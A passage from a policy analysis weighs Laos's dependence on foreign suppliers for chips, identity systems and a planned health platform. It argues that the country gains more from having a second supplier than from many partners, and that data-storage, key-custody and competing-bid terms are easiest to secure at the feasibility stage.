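But Kazakhstan has oil, uranium and other minerals that both powers want, and Laos has less to bargain with. Laos also has no known equivalent of Kazakhstan's membership in Pax Silica. Its agreements with South Korea, Australia and the UN mostly provide skills and advice, which are valuable but don't replace a supplier of chips or identity systems.

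Magliveras calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state", which is a reason to doubt that it makes Laos's position more balanced. Neither Magliveras nor Bitabar writes specifically about Laos. But the debt and the Chinese majority stake in Laos's power grid company support the more pessimistic view, since a government that regularly needs leniency from a creditor will find it hard to turn down that creditor's projects.

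Having a second possible supplier for the same thing protects Laos more than having many partners. Laos has more than one option for mobile networks and, thanks to open models, for language AI. It has only one supplier for identity records, and Korean training courses would not help much if the Vietnamese system failed.

The health platform is the best place to apply the cabinet's principle, because it is still at the feasibility-study stage. MTC could require the developer to store records in a standard format, leave the encryption keys with the health ministry and train Lao staff to run the system. It could also ask for a competing bid. These terms would be useful under any of the three readings of neutrality and are far easier to get before the first hospital joins.
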